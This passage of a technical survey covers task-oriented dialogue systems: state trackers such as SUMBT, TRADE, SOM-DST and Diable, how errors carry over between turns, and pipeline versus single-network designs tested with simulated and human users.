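| SimpleTOD | 72.8% | 63.4% | 9.4 points |
| SOLOIST | 79.3% | 72.9% | 6.4 points |
| BORT | 88.8% | 85.8% | 3.0 points |

SimpleTOD predicted the full dialogue state correctly on only about 56% of turns in MultiWOZ 2.1, yet using its own states instead of the annotated ones lowered its success rate by less than ten points. Some of the apparent errors were faults in the labels, and others probably concerned slots that didn't affect whether the dialogue succeeded.

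The comparison is also noisy. SimpleTOD received correct database results in both columns, which probably understates the difference between them. In another version, it received no database results, and its success rate was higher with its own states (70.1%) than with the correct ones (67.1%). This version had the best overall score of those that generated their own states. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues blame discrepancies between the states and the database, such as different spellings of a restaurant's name. It is still worrying that a benchmark could favour a system that writes its reply without knowing whether any restaurant matches.

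Bad choices of action also caused failures, in addition to wrong states. When the researchers gave SimpleTOD the correct action as well as the correct state, its success rate rose from 72.8% to 83.2%. This probably overstates the harm from bad choices, because the "correct" action is what the person in the recording did, and other actions may also have been good.

### Training a network to repair its state

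*BORT* (Sun, Bao and colleagues, 2022) added two exercises to the usual training. In the first, back reconstruction, the network has to recreate its input from the internal numbers it uses to write the dialogue state. If those numbers no longer encode the word "Thai", the network can't recreate the user's sentence, and the resulting error trains it to keep that information.

The second exercise, denoising, addresses mistakes that have already happened. Each word in the previous state and reply has a 15% chance of being deleted or masked, and the researchers train the network to restore what is missing. In one example, it receives a damaged record of a taxi booking and has to write `taxi_destination=stevenage train station`. Masking words without training the network to restore them gave a success rate of 77.6%, slightly below the unmodified system's 78.8%.

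The success rate rose seven points to 85.8%. About 2.6 points came from replacing values in the user's words with placeholders before the network wrote its reply. The two exercises together added the other 4.4 points, and each added roughly three when used alone.

In the examples, BORT avoids mistakes that an earlier system, MinTL, made. When a user asked for a "europeon" restaurant, MinTL copied the misspelling into its state and replied that there were none. BORT wrote `european` and found one. When another user asked about Jesus College, MinTL recorded a request for any college, while BORT recorded the name.

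Sun and colleagues also masked up to 20% of the words in otherwise correct states, and BORT's lead over the unmodified system grew as they masked more. This is only weak evidence that BORT can recover from real mistakes, because a masked word is visibly missing, while nothing marks a value such as `food=turkish` as wrong. The main test was also somewhat lenient, because the tracker received the correct previous reply at every turn instead of the one BORT had written.

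The scores also depend on the scoring program. Under a standardised program written by other researchers, BORT's success rate was 77.4% instead of 85.8%, and its lead over SOLOIST shrank from 12.9 points to 5.0.

### The case for and against a single network

The best argument for a single network is that it is easier to maintain. It has no confirmation threshold between tracking and acting to retune after an update. One training run with one objective adjusts every step, and there are no separate teams to coordinate. Developers also have fewer data formats to define, but the model still needs some structure. When Hosseini-Asl and colleagues removed the markers that separate speakers and end each segment, SimpleTOD's joint goal accuracy fell from 55.8% to 16.8%.

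A network like this can also be easy to correct by example. Peng and colleagues trained SOLOIST on ten dialogues per domain, let people talk to it, and had a teacher correct five of the resulting dialogues. Its success rate on restaurants rose from 10% to 32%. Adding five fully labelled dialogues instead raised it only to 27% and took 396 edits, compared with 61 for the corrections. But the success rate on hotels stayed at 22.5% after the corrections.

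One of the main objections to using a single network is the amount of labelled dialogue it needs. A team can train an NLU module on single sentences, but SimpleTOD learned from more than 8,000 complete dialogues with a state and an action for every system turn. Pretraining reduces this requirement, as SOLOIST showed with 50 dialogues, but SOLOIST still failed almost half the time in that setting, which is too often for use with customers. *A Probabilistic End-To-End Task-Oriented Dialog Model with Latent Belief States* (2020) proposes treating the state as a hidden variable, so that a network can also learn from dialogues without state labels.

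Control over the system's replies is harder to recover. The program around SimpleTOD can block a booking until the customer has logged in, but it can't easily stop the network from writing that the table is booked. A hybrid code network can rule out that sentence with a mask because it chooses its replies from a fixed list, but a developer has to write the list, and the system can't say anything else.

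Changing one part of a single network without affecting the rest is also hard. If a restaurant chain adds a slot for outdoor seating, its engineers have to retrain the weights that also handle trains, taxis and the wording of replies. Retraining can change other answers too, so the engineers would need to test the whole system again. As a compromise, Le and colleagues built UniConv with two distinct components, a tracker and a part that chooses actions and writes replies, but trained them together. UniConv passes the action to the reply as a list of numbers instead of a fixed label, which preserves more information but is harder for a developer to read.

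## State trackers without fixed lists of values, 2017 to 2025

Adding a slot, such as one for outdoor seating, can take a lot of work even when the tracker is a separate module. Trackers of the mid-2010s typically needed a list of the slot's possible values and labelled dialogues in which users asked for them. Many also needed a semantic dictionary, a hand-written list of other ways to express each value, such as "affordable", "budget" and "low-cost" for `price=cheap`. Researchers removed these requirements one at a time, but each new method still needed some work or computation that grew with the number of slots.

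### Scoring each candidate value

Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) removed the dictionary in *Neural Belief Tracker*. For each pair on the list, such as `food=Italian`, their tracker uses the user's sentence and the system's last action to decide whether the user has just expressed that pair. As with the separate slot probabilities in the 2014 challenge, the total is the sum of the slots' value counts rather than their product, so the challenge's restaurant task has only 212 pairs.

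The tracker represents each word by a vector, a list of numbers learned beforehand from other text, and words with similar meanings have similar vectors. This lets it match "inexpensive" to `price=cheap` even if the word never appeared in its training dialogues. To interpret a bare "yes", it compares the candidate pair with the pair that the system has just asked about:

m = (c_slot · t_slot)(c_value · t_value) r

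Here c is the candidate, t is what the system asked about, and r represents the user's sentence. A dot product is large when its two vectors are similar, so a "yes" after "How about Turkish food?" counts strongly towards `food=Turkish` and very little towards `area=centre`.

On WOZ 2.0, a collection of typed restaurant dialogues, the tracker's joint goal accuracy was 84.2%. A tracker that needed exact matches scored 70.8%, or 83.7% with a dictionary of 38 rephrasings. The word vectors that replaced this dictionary were not significantly better than it. With a popular general-purpose set of vectors, accuracy fell to 80.1%, slightly worse than with vectors initialized at random, probably because that set places opposites such as "north" and "south" close together.

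Mrkšić and colleagues trained a separate copy of the network for each slot, so the number of parameters grows with the number of slots but not with the number of values. Computation grows with the number of slot-value pairs, and so does the training set, because every sentence becomes one example per pair, nearly all of them negative. This is manageable for 212 pairs, but MultiWOZ 2.1 has 4,510, according to *Efficient Dialogue State Tracking by Selectively Overwriting Memory*.

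Lee, Lee and Kim (2019), in *SUMBT*, used a single network for all slots. It treats the slot's name, such as "restaurant – price range", as a question about the conversation. BERT, a pretrained language model, turns the words into vectors, and the network gives the most weight to those relevant to the slot. It combines them with its memory of earlier turns to produce a vector ŷ, which should be close to the vector y of the correct value. The probability of a value v depends on its distance d from ŷ:

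P(v) = exp(−d(ŷ, y_v)) / Σ exp(−d(ŷ, y_v′))

The sum covers every value v′ on the slot's list. If the list has only Thai, at distance 1, and Turkish, at distance 3, Thai has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. The network has no separate output for each value, so a developer can add Tibetan food just by adding its vector to the list.

Sharing one network across slots also improved accuracy. SUMBT scored 91.0% on WOZ 2.0, compared with 89.1% when the researchers trained the same network separately for each slot. On MultiWOZ it scored 42.4%, about seven points more than the best earlier tracker in the comparison. SUMBT's size doesn't depend on the number of slots, but it must still process each slot at every turn and compare the result with all of that slot's values. It also can't output a value that isn't on the list.

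### Copying values from the conversation

For some slots, a complete list is impractical. Users of a taxi service can name any street or building, and the MultiWOZ 2.1 training dialogues alone contain 373 taxi destinations. Wu et al. (2019) removed the list in *Transferable Multi-Domain State Generator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*. Their tracker, TRADE, considers each combination of domain and slot separately. A classifier decides whether the conversation has filled the slot, and a generator writes the value word by word. The generator can choose a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the conversation:

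P(w) = α · P_vocabulary(w) + (1 − α) · P_copy(w)

Suppose a user asks for a taxi to a street that is missing from the training data. The vocabulary distribution gives the street's name a probability of almost zero, but the copying mechanism gives it 0.9. If α is 0.2, the total is about 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so TRADE can still record the street. Like the partitions in the Hidden Information State model, copying avoids work on values that nobody mentions.

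The generator uses the same parameters for every slot, apart from a start symbol that identifies the domain and slot, so what it learns about copying a train's departure time can help it with taxis. TRADE's joint goal accuracy was 48.62% on the five main domains of MultiWOZ and 60.58% on one domain left out of its training. The second test ignores the slots of the other domains, and joint goal accuracy also rewards a tracker for leaving slots empty until the user reaches the subject, so the higher score does not mean that the unfamiliar domain was easier to track.

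A pretrained language model can make better use of a slot's meaning. *Zero Shot Generalization in Dialog State Tracking through Generative Question Answering* used such a model to answer plain-language questions about unfamiliar slots, which raised accuracy on unseen domains in MultiWOZ 2.1 by up to nine points.

TRADE's computation still grows in proportion to the number of slots, because it generates all 30 values at every turn, although only about one of them changes. *CREDIT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) first writes a sketch of the state, with only the names of the domains and slots mentioned so far, and then fills in the values. This takes one run of the network regardless of how many slots the service has, and only the output gets longer as the user fills more of them. But the network has to write each slot's name itself, so it needs training examples that contain the name. TRADE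 receives the slot as part of its input, which makes it slower but easier to extend to new slots.

### Reading a description of each slot

In schema-guided tracking, a service's developer writes a schema with a short description of each slot, and the tracker reads the descriptions along with the conversation. For outdoor seating, the schema might contain the name `outdoor_seating`, the description "whether the restaurant has tables outside" and the possible values yes and no. The schema also describes the service's intents, the things a user can ask it to do, such as finding or booking a restaurant. Slots with a few fixed values still have a list, but the tracker reads it as input and has no outputs tied to particular values.

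*The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019) used this format for a competition based on the Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD) data set. The baseline tracker had no domain-specific parameters, so adding a service lengthens the description without adding parameters. If transfer works, the new service also requires no labelled dialogues. The tracker does need more computation to read the extra text, either in one longer input or in a separate run for each slot.

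SGD tests transfer more thoroughly than leaving out one MultiWOZ domain. Its 4,201 test dialogues involve 21 services, only six of which appear in the training data, and 77% of the dialogues use at least one unseen service. However, *SGD-QA* (2021) points out that seen and unseen services can have similar slots and functions. For example, a tracker trained on one restaurant-booking service may be tested on another that calls the number of guests `party_size` instead of `people`. Success in that case shows that a company can change suppliers without retraining the tracker, but it is weaker evidence that the tracker can handle an entirely new kind of task.

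Reading descriptions also makes the tracker sensitive to their wording. SGD-X extends the benchmark with five rewritten versions of every schema, each further from the original than the last. *More Robust Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking via Tree-Based Paraphrase Ranking* (2023) explains the usual test, which runs the same dialogues with all five versions and measures how much accuracy varies relative to its mean. Two of the best schema-guided trackers did significantly worse on the rewritten schemas, according to *Zero-Shot Generalizable End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog System using Context Summarization and Domain Schema* (2023).

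*Description-Driven Task-Oriented Dialog Modeling* (2022) compared readable descriptions with bare slot names and random names. Readable descriptions gave the highest average accuracy and the least variation on SGD-X, followed by bare names and then random names.

A system can give consistent results across rewritten versions of a schema and still do much worse than with the original wording. *SAGE* (2026) tested automatic judges of dialogue agents, which, like state trackers, read schemas. Its own judge gave the same verdict on all five versions in 99.3% of cases, but its F-score fell from 0.864 with the original wording to 0.628. Another judge's F-score fell from 0.784 to 0.498. Almost all of the first judge's loss came from a component that compares the meanings of texts, while its checks on fixed slot identifiers remained stable. Because these systems are evaluators, the drop may differ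 in size for state trackers.

### Editing the last state

Another way to save computation is to keep the previous state and change only what is new. SOM-DST, the tracker from *Efficient Dialogue State Tracking by Selectively Overwriting Memory*, reads the last two turns and its previous state, then chooses one of four operations for each slot:

- CARRYOVER keeps the old value.
- UPDATE writes a new value, using TRADE's method of generating and copying words.
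- DELETE empties the slot.
- DONTCARE records that the user has no preference.

SOM-DST generates values only for slots marked UPDATE, an average of 1.14 per turn, while TRADE generates values for all 30. SOM-DST takes 27 milliseconds per turn, compared with TRADE's 340, and its accuracy on MultiWOZ 2.1 is 53.01%, compared with 45.60%. It still classifies an operation for all 30 slots, so some of its computation grows with the number of slots.

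With this method, mistakes stay in the state, which explains the gap between this 53.01% and the 81.00% that SOM-DST reached when given correct previous states.

In the restaurant example, the state contains `price=cheap`, and the user asks for "Thai food, somewhere downtown". SOM-DST predicts UPDATE for the food but CARRYOVER for the area, so the area remains empty. On the next turn, the user gives the day and the number of guests. The input still contains "downtown", but the tracker predicts CARRYOVER for the area again. In training it always received the correct previous state, which would already have contained `area=centre`, so it learned to predict CARRYOVER for anything the user mentioned a turn earlier. On the third turn, the user gives a time. The input no longer contains "downtown", so the tracker can recover the area only if somebody mentions it again. All three turns count as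 wrong, although the tracker recorded everything else correctly.

A rough calculation suggests that most errors persist like this. If the tracker had an 81% chance of handling each turn correctly and never recovered from a mistake, its state would be right at turn t with probability 0.81ᵗ. The average over seven turns, about the length of a MultiWOZ test dialogue, is 47%, not far below the actual accuracy of 53%. The six-point gap may come from repairs, or from mistakes that cluster in the same dialogues.

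Most of SOM-DST's errors come from choosing the wrong operation. Supplying the correct new values raised accuracy only from 53.01% to 56.37%, while supplying the correct operations raised it to 89.85%. The tracker was particularly bad at removing values, with an F-score of 2.9 for DELETE compared with 80.1 for UPDATE. DELETE accounted for fewer than one in a thousand operations in the training data. If a user drops a requirement without replacing it, SOM-DST will probably keep it.

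*Diable* (Lesci, Fujinuma and colleagues, 2023) simplified the method by treating the state as a table that starts empty. A language model writes commands such as `INSERT restaurant-food = thai` or `DELETE restaurant-area`, and a small program applies them. When nothing changes, the model writes "none". It doesn't have to process every slot in turn, and it runs up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar model that writes out the full list of slots.

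Diable also carries forward mistakes from its previous states. On MultiWOZ 2.1, its accuracy was 53.91% with its own previous states and 80.65% with correct ones. On version 2.4, which has cleaner test labels, the figures were 70.03% and 90.14%. The error rate with its own states was 2.4 times the rate with correct ones on version 2.1 and three times on version 2.4, so faulty labels don't explain the propagation.

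Lesci and colleagues traced more than 60% of all mistakes to propagation from slots that the tracker had missed or filled with the wrong value. Fewer than 2% involved an impossible slot or value, such as a time for a tourist attraction, so checking the output against the schema would catch very few mistakes. Giving Diable four more turns of conversation raised accuracy only from 70.03% to 70.46%, well within the variation between training runs. This fits the restaurant example, where the missed word was still in the tracker's input but the tracker had never learned to recover it.

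### Would rewriting the whole state be better?

The experiments with correct previous states measure how much harm mistakes from earlier turns do, but a team can't obtain those states in practice. The realistic alternative is to predict the whole state again at every turn. Lesci and colleagues trained the same language model to do this from the full conversation. It matched Diable's 53.91% on version 2.1, scored slightly higher than Diable on version 2.2, and scored 67.56% on version 2.4, about 2.5 points lower than Diable.

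Rewriting the state can correct old mistakes, but it can also introduce new ones in any slot. *Fast and Scalable Dialogue State Tracking with Explicit Modular Decomposition* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) shows both a persistent error and a new one in the same conversation. COMER, a tracker that uses its previous state as input, records a taxi's destination as a train's at turn 3, and the mistake is still there at turn 8. TRADE gets the destination right, but by turn 8 it has changed the user's request for hotel internet access from yes to no. *PyTOD* (2025) notes that when a tracker drops a slot it previously had right, the system may ask the user for the same information again.

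Wang and colleagues also compared accuracy before and after the sixth turn in 200 long dialogues. Accuracy fell from 52.2% to 48.9% for SOM-DST, from 48.0% to 46.1% for TRADE, and from 42.5% to 34.0% for SUMBT. Later states contain more slots, so some decline is likely even without mistakes carried over from earlier turns. TRADE's smaller drop is weak evidence for rewriting the state each turn, and SOM-DST remained more accurate in the later turns.

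### Fresh and inherited mistakes in language-model trackers

Large language models can track a dialogue state from instructions and a few examples, without training on the task. Pyun, Park and Jo (2025), in *Improving Dialogue State Tracking through Combinatorial Search for In-Context Examples*, built a program that classifies these models' errors. It first separates fresh mistakes, which come from misreading the current turn, from mistakes already in the previous state. It then sorts both groups into the same seven types, shown here with invented examples.

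| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Missed slot | The user asks for the centre, and the area stays empty |
| Missed deletion | The user drops the price limit, and `price=cheap` remains |
| Missed "don't care" | The user accepts any area, and the tracker doesn't record it |
| Confused slot | The restaurant's area goes into the hotel's area slot |
| Invented slot | The user asks whether a place serves Thai food, and the tracker records a request for it |
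| Wrong value | The user asks for Thai food, and the tracker records Turkish |
| Wrongful overwriting | The tracker changes an old value that the user still wants |

The tests covered four trackers, including ones based on GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3, all old models by 2026. Inherited mistakes were far more common than new ones. Without examples in the prompt, the models' errors were mostly invented slots. With ten examples, most of the models missed slots more often, partly because they did not treat a user's agreement to a suggestion as a request.

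Inherited mistakes make up a large share of the total partly because of how errors are counted. In the restaurant example, the missed area would count as one fresh error and two inherited ones, although the tracker misread only one sentence. Preventing the fresh error would remove all three, so Pyun and colleagues recommend concentrating on the current turn. They chose better examples for the prompt by selecting groups of past dialogues that worked well together. On SGD, a small Llama model with these examples got 54.41% of the changes at each turn right, but only 16.81% of the complete states.

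### The policy's combinations remain

With open-ended tracking, the state designer only has to describe the slots, but the policy still has to select an action in each state. A reply can mention any of 1,024 combinations of ten slots, and slot descriptions don't specify when to confirm a value or what to offer if nothing matches.

One response is to compose each action from parts. A network with ten slots can make ten yes/no choices instead of selecting from 1,024 outputs. If it makes them independently, the probability of an action is

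P(a) = ∏ᵢ P(aᵢ | state)

Making these choices independently can produce bad combinations. Suppose that asking for the area and asking for the price are equally good, but the system should ask only one question at a time. If it decides whether to ask each question independently, with a probability of 0.5, it will ask both a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time. Williams and Young's composite method avoided this by using a hand-written rule to choose among the slots' proposals.

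SimpleTOD and similar networks write the parts in sequence, so each choice can depend on the earlier ones:

P(a) = ∏ₖ P(aₖ | a₁, …, aₖ₋₁, state)

After writing `restaurant request area`, the network can give `restaurant request price` a probability close to zero. The vocabulary now grows with the number of parts instead of the number of combinations. But the network still has to learn from the training dialogues which combinations suit which states, and it can write nonsensical combinations, such as an offer of a restaurant with an apology that there are none.

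A developer can also describe the policy itself. *Schema-Guided Paradigm for Zero-Shot Dialog* (2021) extends the schema to include the expected course of the task and gives it to the network as input, so the network doesn't have to memorise one from training dialogues. *PyTOD* leaves less to the network, because its design guarantees the action the policy requires whenever the dialogue state is correct. Its evaluation therefore covers only the tracking. The guarantee doesn't apply when the state is wrong, and someone still has to decide what the policy should require in each situation.

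## Whole-system tests and repairs to the pipeline, 2020 to 2025

Researchers scored most of the trackers described so far on recorded dialogues, in which no user reacted to a mistake. In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (2020), Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues tested whether such scores predict how well a complete system works. They assembled 16 systems from published modules. Four were pipelines with all the usual modules, ten merged one or two pairs of modules into one network per pair, and two were single networks.

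Every system received the same 1,000 user goals, based on the kinds of request in MultiWOZ. About a third involved one domain, such as restaurants, and the rest involved two or three. A simulated user followed hand-written rules to pursue each goal. It conversed in ordinary English and used its own NLU to interpret the replies. A dialogue succeeded only if, within 20 turns, the system offered something that met every constraint and gave every detail the user asked for.

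### Module scores and task success

| System | Simulated success |
|---|---|
| NLU based on BERT, hand-written tracker and policy, replies retrieved from the corpus | 80.9% |
| Same, with an older neural NLU | 77.6% |
| Same as the first, with a policy trained by reinforcement learning | 54.1% |
| Same as the first, with a neural sentence generator | 43.0% |
| DAMD, a single network | 48.5% |
| Sequicity, a single network | 11.8% |

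The best system, in which only the NLU was trained, also handled longer tasks best. On samples of 100 goals each, its success rate fell from 87% with one domain to 69% with three, while DAMD's fell from 65% to 12%. Sequicity did badly partly because its belief span lists values without their slots, so when a user is arranging both a hotel and a restaurant, "centre" could belong to either.

Better module scores did not reliably produce better systems. The neural sentence generator's output was closer to the recorded replies than the retrieved sentences were, but using it instead nearly halved the success rate. Some of that loss may come from the simulator, because the simulated user's NLU was built from the same corpus as the retrieved sentences and may have interpreted them more accurately than newly generated ones.

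The trackers gave the clearest contradiction. Takanobu and colleagues put four of them in front of the same hand-written policy:

| Tracker | Joint goal accuracy | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| COMER | 48.79% | 17.3% |
| TRADE | 48.62% | 22.4% |
| SUMBT | 46.65% | 27.8% |
| MDBT | 15.57% | 18.8% |

The first three are within about two points of each other on accuracy, so a change in their order is not very surprising. COMER's result is harder to explain, because it completed slightly fewer tasks than MDBT despite being three times as accurate. The researchers suggest that errors in the MultiWOZ labels distorted the accuracy scores.

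### A correct state that leaves out the question

All four trackers also did far worse than the NLU and hand-written tracker they replaced. Takanobu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the trackers' output format, which could not hold some information.

Suppose the system has offered The House, and the user asks for its phone number. An NLU module would produce the dialogue act `request(phone)`, which the hand-written tracker passes to the policy. TRADE and SUMBT skip this step and turn the conversation directly into slots and values, so their output is still `price=cheap, food=Thai, area=centre`. That output is correct and would earn full marks for joint goal accuracy, but it gives the policy no sign that the user has asked for anything.

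We can call this interface loss. Unlike in error propagation, the module's output is correct, but its format has no place for something the next module needs. Even a perfect tracker would have this problem, so improving joint goal accuracy would not solve it. The designers would have to add the user's intent to the tracker's output or let the policy read the user's words.

LaRL, one of the networks in the study, combines the policy with NLG and does read the user's latest sentence, so comparing it with the hand-written policy is a rough test of the explanation.

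| Source of the dialogue state | Success with the hand-written policy | Success with LaRL |
|---|---|---|
| NLU and hand-written tracker | 80.9% | 47.7% |
| SUMBT | 27.8% | 40.4% |
| TRADE | 22.4% | 30.8% |

Switching to SUMBT eliminated about two thirds of the successes with the hand-written policy but only 15% with LaRL. With TRADE, the losses were 72% and 35%, respectively. We would expect this difference if LaRL recovered the missing intent from the sentence, although LaRL's frequent failures for other reasons confound the comparison. The remaining losses probably include ordinary tracking errors. In one sample conversation, the SUMBT system gets the price range wrong, and the simulated user then repeatedly asks for a postcode without getting it.

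How much information is lost between modules depends on how designers define the state. In the 2014 tracking challenge, the state included the user's search method, but the usual MultiWOZ score covers only constraints. Single networks such as SimpleTOD largely avoid the problem because they generate each reply with the whole conversation as input.

### The same systems with people

Takanobu and colleagues then hired 100 online workers to talk to each of five systems and judge whether they had completed the task.

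| System | Simulated success | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| NLU based on BERT, otherwise hand-built | 80.9% | 62% |
| SUMBT with the hand-written policy | 27.8% | 27% |
| DAMD | 48.5% | 23% |
| NLU and hand-written tracker with LaRL | 47.7% | 23% |
| SUMBT with LaRL | 40.4% | 14% |

The hand-built pipeline kept its large lead with human users. The success rates of the three systems that generated their replies with neural networks fell by more than half, and two of them did slightly worse than the SUMBT system they had easily beaten in simulation. The researchers attributed the drop to the networks and the simulated user being built from the same limited corpus, whereas people phrase things in more varied ways. For individual systems, the correlation between simulated and human results ranged from 0.46 to 0.72. The researchers concluded that simulation is useful early in development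 but greatly overestimates success with people.

None of the 16 systems was a single network built on a pretrained language model like GPT-2, and two competitions suggest that this mattered. *Results of the Multi-Domain Task-Completion Dialog Challenge* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest in which most teams entered pipelines. The winner in simulation, with 88.8%, combined a BERT-based NLU with elaborate rules. A GPT-2 system came fifth in simulation, with 79.4%, but first with human judges, with 68.3% to the runner-up's 65.8%. That margin is small for roughly a hundred conversations per system, but the judges' ratings of how well the two systems understood them differed more clearly, at 4.15 and 3.54 out of 5.

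A year later, eight of the ten teams entered single networks. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Domain Task Completion Dialog Challenge II at DSTC9*, report that the best reached 93% in simulation and 74.8% with people. Pipelines had narrowly lost their lead by then. One built from trained modules came sixth in simulation but fourth with people, at 70.6%.

The second contest also exposed a weakness in human judgements, since workers who cannot see the database cannot tell whether a phone number is right. The organisers therefore asked workers to enter the details they had been given, and checked them. With this check, the winner's success rate fell from 79.4% to 70.2%, and its score of 74.8% is the average of the two. The organisers' own baseline, made of 76 small hybrid code networks, fell from 82.4% to 56.8%. The 62% for the hand-built pipeline in the 2020 study relied on workers'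 unchecked judgements, so it may be too high.

### Training the NLU and policy inside the pipeline

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Joint System-Wise Optimization for Pipeline Goal-Oriented Dialog System*, tried to find out which module was holding the pipeline back. They kept the hand-written tracker and reply templates, and trained the NLU and policy together in conversations with a simulated user:

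1. They first train the NLU on MultiWOZ. They train the policy in conversations where dialogue acts pass directly between the two sides, as though nobody ever misunderstood anything.
2. In the joint stage, the simulated user picks a dialogue act, such as `inform(food=Thai)`, and a template turns it into a sentence. The program saves both. Since the act came first, the sentence already has a correct label.
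3. The system's own NLU reads the sentence and may get it wrong. The policy chooses its reply from whatever the NLU and tracker produce.
4. The policy earns a large reward if the dialogue succeeds and a penalty half that size if it fails. It also earns a bonus for replies that the simulated user's NLU reads correctly.
5. After each batch of conversations, the program updates the policy from the rewards. It updates the NLU on a mixture of four generated sentences to every one from MultiWOZ.

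Lin and colleagues also changed how the policy chooses combinations of acts. The existing version made a separate yes/no choice for each act using a fixed threshold, so it always did the same thing in the same state and had little chance of discovering anything better. Their version first draws the number of acts k from a Poisson distribution, then draws each act from a list of 209. The probability of a combination is

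π(a | s) = (λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!) · ∏ᵢ p(dᵢ | s)

where dᵢ is the i-th act drawn and λ is the average number of acts for the state s. If λ is 2, the policy draws two acts 27% of the time and one or three acts another 45%, so it keeps trying replies of different lengths.

| Policy and training | Simulated success |
|---|---|
| Learned policy, trained as if the other modules were perfect | 74.1% |
| Learned policy, trained on the real NLU's output | 77.7% |
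| With the new way of drawing acts | 80.3% |
| With generated sentences for the NLU as well | 90.2% |
| With the bonus for readable replies as well | 93.8% |
| Hand-written policy, original NLU | 81.6% |
| Hand-written policy, improved NLU | 91.4% |

The first two rows show that training the policy on realistic mistakes added only 3.6 points in this pipeline. The 20-questions study did not measure this effect separately. The generated sentences added 9.9 points with the learned policy and 9.8 with the hand-written one. Lin and colleagues conclude that the NLU was the bottleneck.

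The hand-written policy is also a counterexample to module mismatch. Its designers tuned it before the improved NLU existed, yet it gained almost ten points without adjustment, probably because it acts on the labels the NLU produces and has no confidence threshold that a new version could invalidate.

But the bottleneck may have been the NLU's handling of the test user's phrasing, rather than its general ability to understand people. The generated sentences it trained on came from the same kind of template program as the test user's sentences. The bonus is open to a similar objection, because it trains the policy to produce replies that suit one particular simulated user. Lin and colleagues introduced it because that simulated user sometimes misread good replies, which is a fault in the test rather than in the dialogue system.

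They also asked 20 people to hold 100 conversations with each of four systems, and checked the answers against the database. The full system and the hand-written policy with the improved NLU each succeeded in 78% of conversations. An extended version of SOLOIST, a single network, succeeded in 77%, although in simulation it had scored 83.5%, ten points behind the full system. With people, the learned policy therefore showed no advantage over the hand-written one, and the pipeline showed almost none over the single network.

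It is harder to tell how much the improved NLU helped people, because the paper doesn't give the exact result for the fourth system, the original hand-built pipeline. It instead uses the 62% from the earlier study by Takanobu and colleagues, which had different participants and no check against the database. Lin and colleagues say the pipeline scored below 62% in their own test, so a substantial gain is likely.

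### Correcting a module's output from outside

This kind of training only works if the team can retrain the modules. Rules can't be trained by gradient descent, and a company that rents its NLU from another firm usually can't retrain it. Ohashi and Higashinaka (2022), in *Post-processing Networks*, left the modules unchanged and placed a small trainable network after each of the NLU, tracker and policy. Each network corrects its module's output before the next module receives it.

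The network receives the output as a list of ones and zeros. For the NLU, the list has 175 entries, one for each kind of dialogue act the NLU can output. The network also receives the latest state of every module, including confidence scores where they exist, and produces a new list. Changing a zero to a one adds an item, and the reverse deletes one. A simple conversion program copies the values from the original output.

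This design can only partly correct a misheard food type. If the NLU produces `inform(food=Turkish, area=centre)`, the network can delete the food, and the policy can then ask for it. The network can't change Turkish to Thai, because the ones and zeros don't encode the values.

Training begins with about 1,000 simulated dialogues, from which each network learns to copy its module's output unchanged. Reinforcement learning then gives all three networks the same reward, which is 40 points for a completed task minus one point for every turn. Updating all three together made training unstable, probably because each was adjusting to others that were also changing. Updating a random selection of them in each round worked better.

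The three networks raised the simulated success rate from 43.3% to 66.1% on a pipeline whose policy had learned by imitating MultiWOZ dialogues. Using a network only for the policy raised it to 65.8%. Retraining the policy itself raised it to 71.9%, about six points more than the three networks achieved without changing the module. The networks did not improve the hand-built pipeline, which scored 84.1% without them and 84.0% with them.

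### One language model for every module

Ohashi and Higashinaka (2025), in *Universal Post-Processing Networks for Joint Optimization of Modules in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, replaced the separate networks with a single language model, a medium-sized GPT-2. It reads the conversation, a module's input and output, and a label naming the module, then writes a corrected output. Because the output is text, the model can replace one word with another, such as Turkish with Thai. It can also correct the final reply and the output of modules that don't produce dialogue acts. If nothing needs changing, it writes only a "copy" token, which saves time.

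No collection of corrected module outputs existed to train the model on, so the researchers made one. They recorded 10,000 turns from each system, replaced the module's output at one turn with its output from another turn where the conversation was similar, and trained the model to restore the original. This assumes that the original outputs were mostly right, and it teaches the model more about what each module's output should look like than about the mistakes the module tends to make. The model learns about those mistakes through reinforcement learning, which again mainly rewards completing the task quickly.

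A reward at the end of a conversation says little about which of perhaps 30 corrections helped. This is the credit assignment problem again. The 2025 method tackles it by treating each module's correction, instead of each whole turn, as one step in the decision process. A second network, the critic, estimates the total future reward V before every step. The basic measure of how well a correction turned out is

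δ = r + γ · V(next step) − V(this step)

where r is the immediate reward (−0.1 until the dialogue ends) and γ is a discount factor of 0.99. After the NLU's correction, the next step is the tracker's. After the reply's correction, it is the NLU's in the following turn.

Suppose the model adds a missing `area=centre` to the NLU's output but later deletes a useful act from the policy's. We can invent some estimates from the critic and ignore the discount:

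| Correction | V before | V after | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLU | 5.0 | 5.6 | +0.5 |
| Tracker | 5.6 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Policy | 5.6 | 5.0 | −0.7 |
| Reply | 5.0 | 5.1 | 0.0 |

The total for the turn is −0.3. If all four corrections shared that result, training would discourage the good one along with the bad one. Treating each correction as a separate step distinguishes them, although less sharply than in the table, because the full method also includes part of what happens at later steps. When Ohashi and Higashinaka went back to one shared estimate per turn, training became unstable in its second half and the final success rate was lower.

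Another option is to reward the intermediate steps directly. Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding What Matters*, trained a single network with one reward for each correct slot value and another for each requested detail in its reply. Together, the two rewards raised the network's success score on MultiWOZ 2.0 from 81.8% to 92.4%. But the method needs a labelled state for every turn, and the reward for understanding, as written, scores a wrong value such as `food=Turkish` no lower than an empty food slot. A wrong value usually does more harm in a live conversation, but the test used recorded dialogues, so it could not measure that harm.

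The table gives simulated success rates for the universal model and for a combination of earlier correctors, namely the 2022 networks and a separate language model that rephrased replies.

| Original system | No correction | Earlier correctors | Universal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-based NLU, otherwise hand-built | 83.7% | 85.3% | 90.6% |
| Same, with a policy trained by reinforcement learning | 69.2% | 70.6% | 89.4% |
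| D3ST tracker, hand-written policy | 58.5% | 67.6% | 85.1% |
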